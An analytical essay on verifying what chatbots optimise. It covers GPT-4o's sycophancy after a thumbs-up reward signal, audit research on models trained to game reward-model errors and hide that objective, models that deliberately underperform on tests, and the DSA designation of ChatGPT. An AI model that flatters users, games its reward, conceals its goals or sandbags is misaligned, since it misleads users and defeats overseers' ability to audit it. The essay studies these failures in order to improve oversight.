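| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total before | Total with thumbs at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The frank answer still scores higher on the main signal, but the flattering one now gets the higher total. At a weight of 0.5, the frank answer would have stayed ahead, by 1.05 to 1.00. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights. A platform can undo this kind of harm in a feed by changing a number, but OpenAI couldn't, because the training had already altered the model.

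OpenAI says that A/B tests like this one measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things. It had therefore tested the model partly on the same kind of feedback it had used to train it. Meta's test of Reels had the same flaw.

Users noticed the flattery, but they couldn't have known about the new reward signal. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it admits that its release notes said too little about what had changed. Its account of the cause is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company, particularly the admission that it overrode its own testers. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It could have established the cause by training the same model with and without the thumbs signal, but it reported no such test, and outsiders can't run one.

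An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Neither post explains how OpenAI would measure that satisfaction. The flattery was blatant enough for the company to act within days, but a milder version might have passed the same tests and remained in the model.

### Asking the same question a thousand times

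Outsiders can run experiments on a chatbot without recruiting any users. A feed changes every time someone opens it, but a tester can start hundreds of fresh conversations with a chatbot and ask the same question in each, varying one detail.

Suppose a tester sends a mediocre business plan to a chatbot 1,000 times. In half of the conversations the tester claims to have written the plan, and in the other half to have received it from a stranger. The chatbot recommends investing in 70% of the first group and 55% of the second. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of

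1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.55 × 0.45/500) ≈ 0.06

or six points. The chatbot clearly flatters authors, and the tester needed neither volunteers nor the company's help to find this out. An experiment on a live feed needs thousands of people to detect a typical effect.

But the tester has to use the same product as the public. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour on 27 April through the system prompt alone, and it found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse. A tester who uses the developer API, with no memory and a different system prompt, may therefore get better or worse answers than ordinary users.

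Results also go out of date. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses automatically when those conditions change.

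A model's answers about what it is trying to achieve are unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked an ordinary version of Llama, Meta's freely available model, 22 yes-or-no questions. It falsely confessed on four of them, for example by agreeing that it had a hidden objective. A confession is therefore weak evidence of a bad objective, and a denial is no better as evidence against one, because developers can train a model to deny having one.

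### Looking for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, reports a blind test of whether investigators can discover what a model is optimising. One group trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that objective. If a reward model overrated answers that end with a compliment, for instance, a model with this objective would add compliments whether or not anyone wanted them. This is an extreme case of proxy divergence, because the model optimises the score at the user's expense.

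*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators had to uncover 52 such errors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, adds that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Four teams are too few to prove a rule, but people who check ChatGPT or Claude from outside lack the training data too, like the team that failed.

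Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of as a conversation. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse, and one meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have. The best tool's result is encouraging for outsiders, who rarely get to see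 a model's internals, though public chat apps don't normally let them have a model continue plain text.

Some of the planted behaviours, such as always flattering people or steering conversations towards emotional attachment, are directly relevant to user value. The agent reliably identified both of these through ordinary chat. It had more trouble with behaviours that appear only in particular situations. It also did worse on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stricter training against confessing. Its success rate on those models, averaged across all the tools, was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest kind of model.

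These rates provide little information about false alarms, because every model in the benchmark had something for auditors to find. Kocher and colleagues describe another exercise, in which auditors examined two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three that didn't. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Auditors who wrongly accuse honest companies are not much use to the public, so future benchmarks should include more models with nothing to find.

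It is also uncertain whether success with planted behaviours carries over to those that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this unclear, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that planted behaviours may be easier to find. Nobody planted the flattery in GPT-4o, which came from a mixture of changes that had each seemed helpful. (Several authors of the benchmark work at Anthropic, so one of the companies making claims about user value is also developing the methods for checking them.)

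Kocher and colleagues compare a model with the version it came from. A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score. They run both versions on ordinary web text and calculate, for each word,

change = score after the extra training − score before it

The words whose scores rise most after extra training often give a clue to what that training taught. A model trained on documents about baking may favour "cake" even in a text about something else. In models with planted biases, this method found words related to more than a third of the biases, without researchers specifying what to look for. Comparing GPT-4o before and after the April update might have revealed a rise in words of praise, but it would have required scores from both versions, and OpenAI controls access to those.

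### What tests of answers leave out

Even a perfect audit of a model's behaviour wouldn't show whether people are better off for using it, because the model's value depends on what people do with its answers after the point where a test stops recording.

Two chatbots could each solve 95% of a set of maths problems, with the first leading students through the steps and the second giving the answer straight away. After a term, the first chatbot's users might average 70 points on an exam taken without help, and the second's 60. A test that only marks the chatbots' answers would rate them equally. A more careful tester could also grade the explanations, but would still not know whether the students read them.

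The same answer can also be good for one person and bad for another. By Anthropic's standard, Claude can write the code for someone who only wants a working program, but should consider teaching someone who wants to learn. A tester can check whether Claude adapts when users say what they want, but many users never do, and some realise only after months of relying on a chatbot that they wanted something else.

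Finding out takes a long experiment on people. Researchers have more freedom to run one with chatbots than with feeds, because they can build their own chat app on top of a commercial model, make it work on phones, and control everything participants see in it. They can tell the model to be franker with a random half of the participants, then ask everyone six months later whether they are glad of the time they spent using the app.

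But that experiment would test the researchers' instructions, not the reward signals the developer used. To test the thumbs signal, the researchers would need two models that OpenAI had trained identically except for that signal. The versions before and after the April update aren't suitable because they also differed in other ways, such as how fresh their data was.

A holdout that kept some users on last year's model wouldn't isolate the signal's effect either, because it would measure the combined effect of every change since then, as a feed holdout does.

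### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU will soon have more power to examine OpenAI's claims about what its models optimise. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, three and a half times the threshold of 45 million (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

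OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to users' mental well-being, pay for a yearly audit, and give vetted researchers access to non-public data. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". The summary of Stanciuc's article mistakenly gives OpenAI until the end of November 2026, but the article itself says four months, which would run to the end of December.

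It is much less clear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. According to the business news site PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the 159.1 million figure includes only people who use ChatGPT for search. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers retrieving information but not conversation. The DSA should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but it may not when the same user goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

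Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision more broadly. They point out that it doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". But Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging, which suggests it can regulate one part of an app without regulating another. Before the designation, the expert Barata told Tech Policy Press that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

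The broader reading makes more practical sense. People move between searching and chatting in one conversation, and a reward signal that makes a model flattering can affect its answers whether or not it has searched the web. But the Commission hasn't settled the question, and OpenAI has an interest in the narrower reading.

Whether the DSA covers ChatGPT's chat function matters a great deal for checking claims about user value, because the GPT-4o episode was about conversation. If it does, a vetted researcher could link sycophancy to mental well-being and ask for the results of the A/B test that preceded the April update. Otherwise, the researcher may only be able to study how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. Under either reading, Article 27 doesn't require OpenAI to describe the main parameters of its recommendations, because that article doesn't apply to search engines.

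### How far the comparison with platforms goes

AI developers keep their metrics private, just as platforms do. In March 2026 OpenAI updated its page on testing ads in ChatGPT (*การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT*) to report that ads had had no impact on its "consumer trust metrics". Outsiders can't interpret this result without the survey questions, the number of answers and a margin of error.

AI developers and platforms also face increasingly similar commercial pressure. OpenAI plans to bring ads to more countries and offer advertisers more formats and ways to buy. Communicate Online reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned about the strong commercial incentives. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but it could keep that promise and still have a reason to prefer a model that keeps people talking.

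Developers also have considerable control over who evaluates them and how. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it uses a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Very large platforms also choose their auditors, but the DSA gives those auditors a legal right to see internal systems and requires the platforms to publish their reports.

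Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company says. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote auditing, so they have an interest in more auditing, but their account of today's limits agrees with what reviewers found in the audits of platforms. They also list addiction to AI among the risks auditors should cover, so audits would address at least the worst failures of long-term user value.

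AI developers' claims about how their models behave are easier to test than platforms' claims about what their feeds optimise. Anthropic says that Claude should not flatter people, and anyone can test this with a few hundred conversations. A platform's claim to rank for what people find meaningful can't be tested this way, because the result depends on each user's feed and opinion. Testers can also check the results of many chatbot requests, such as whether code runs or a cited article exists, but it is much harder to say what would count as a correct feed.

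Publishing the weights given to different signals would reveal less about a chatbot than about a feed. X applies its weights directly to every post, whereas a chatbot developer applies reward weights only during training, and the finished model contains no separate number for thumbs-up clicks. Even a company that released a whole model would still have to publish its reward signals separately, along with the metrics it used to choose that version over the others.
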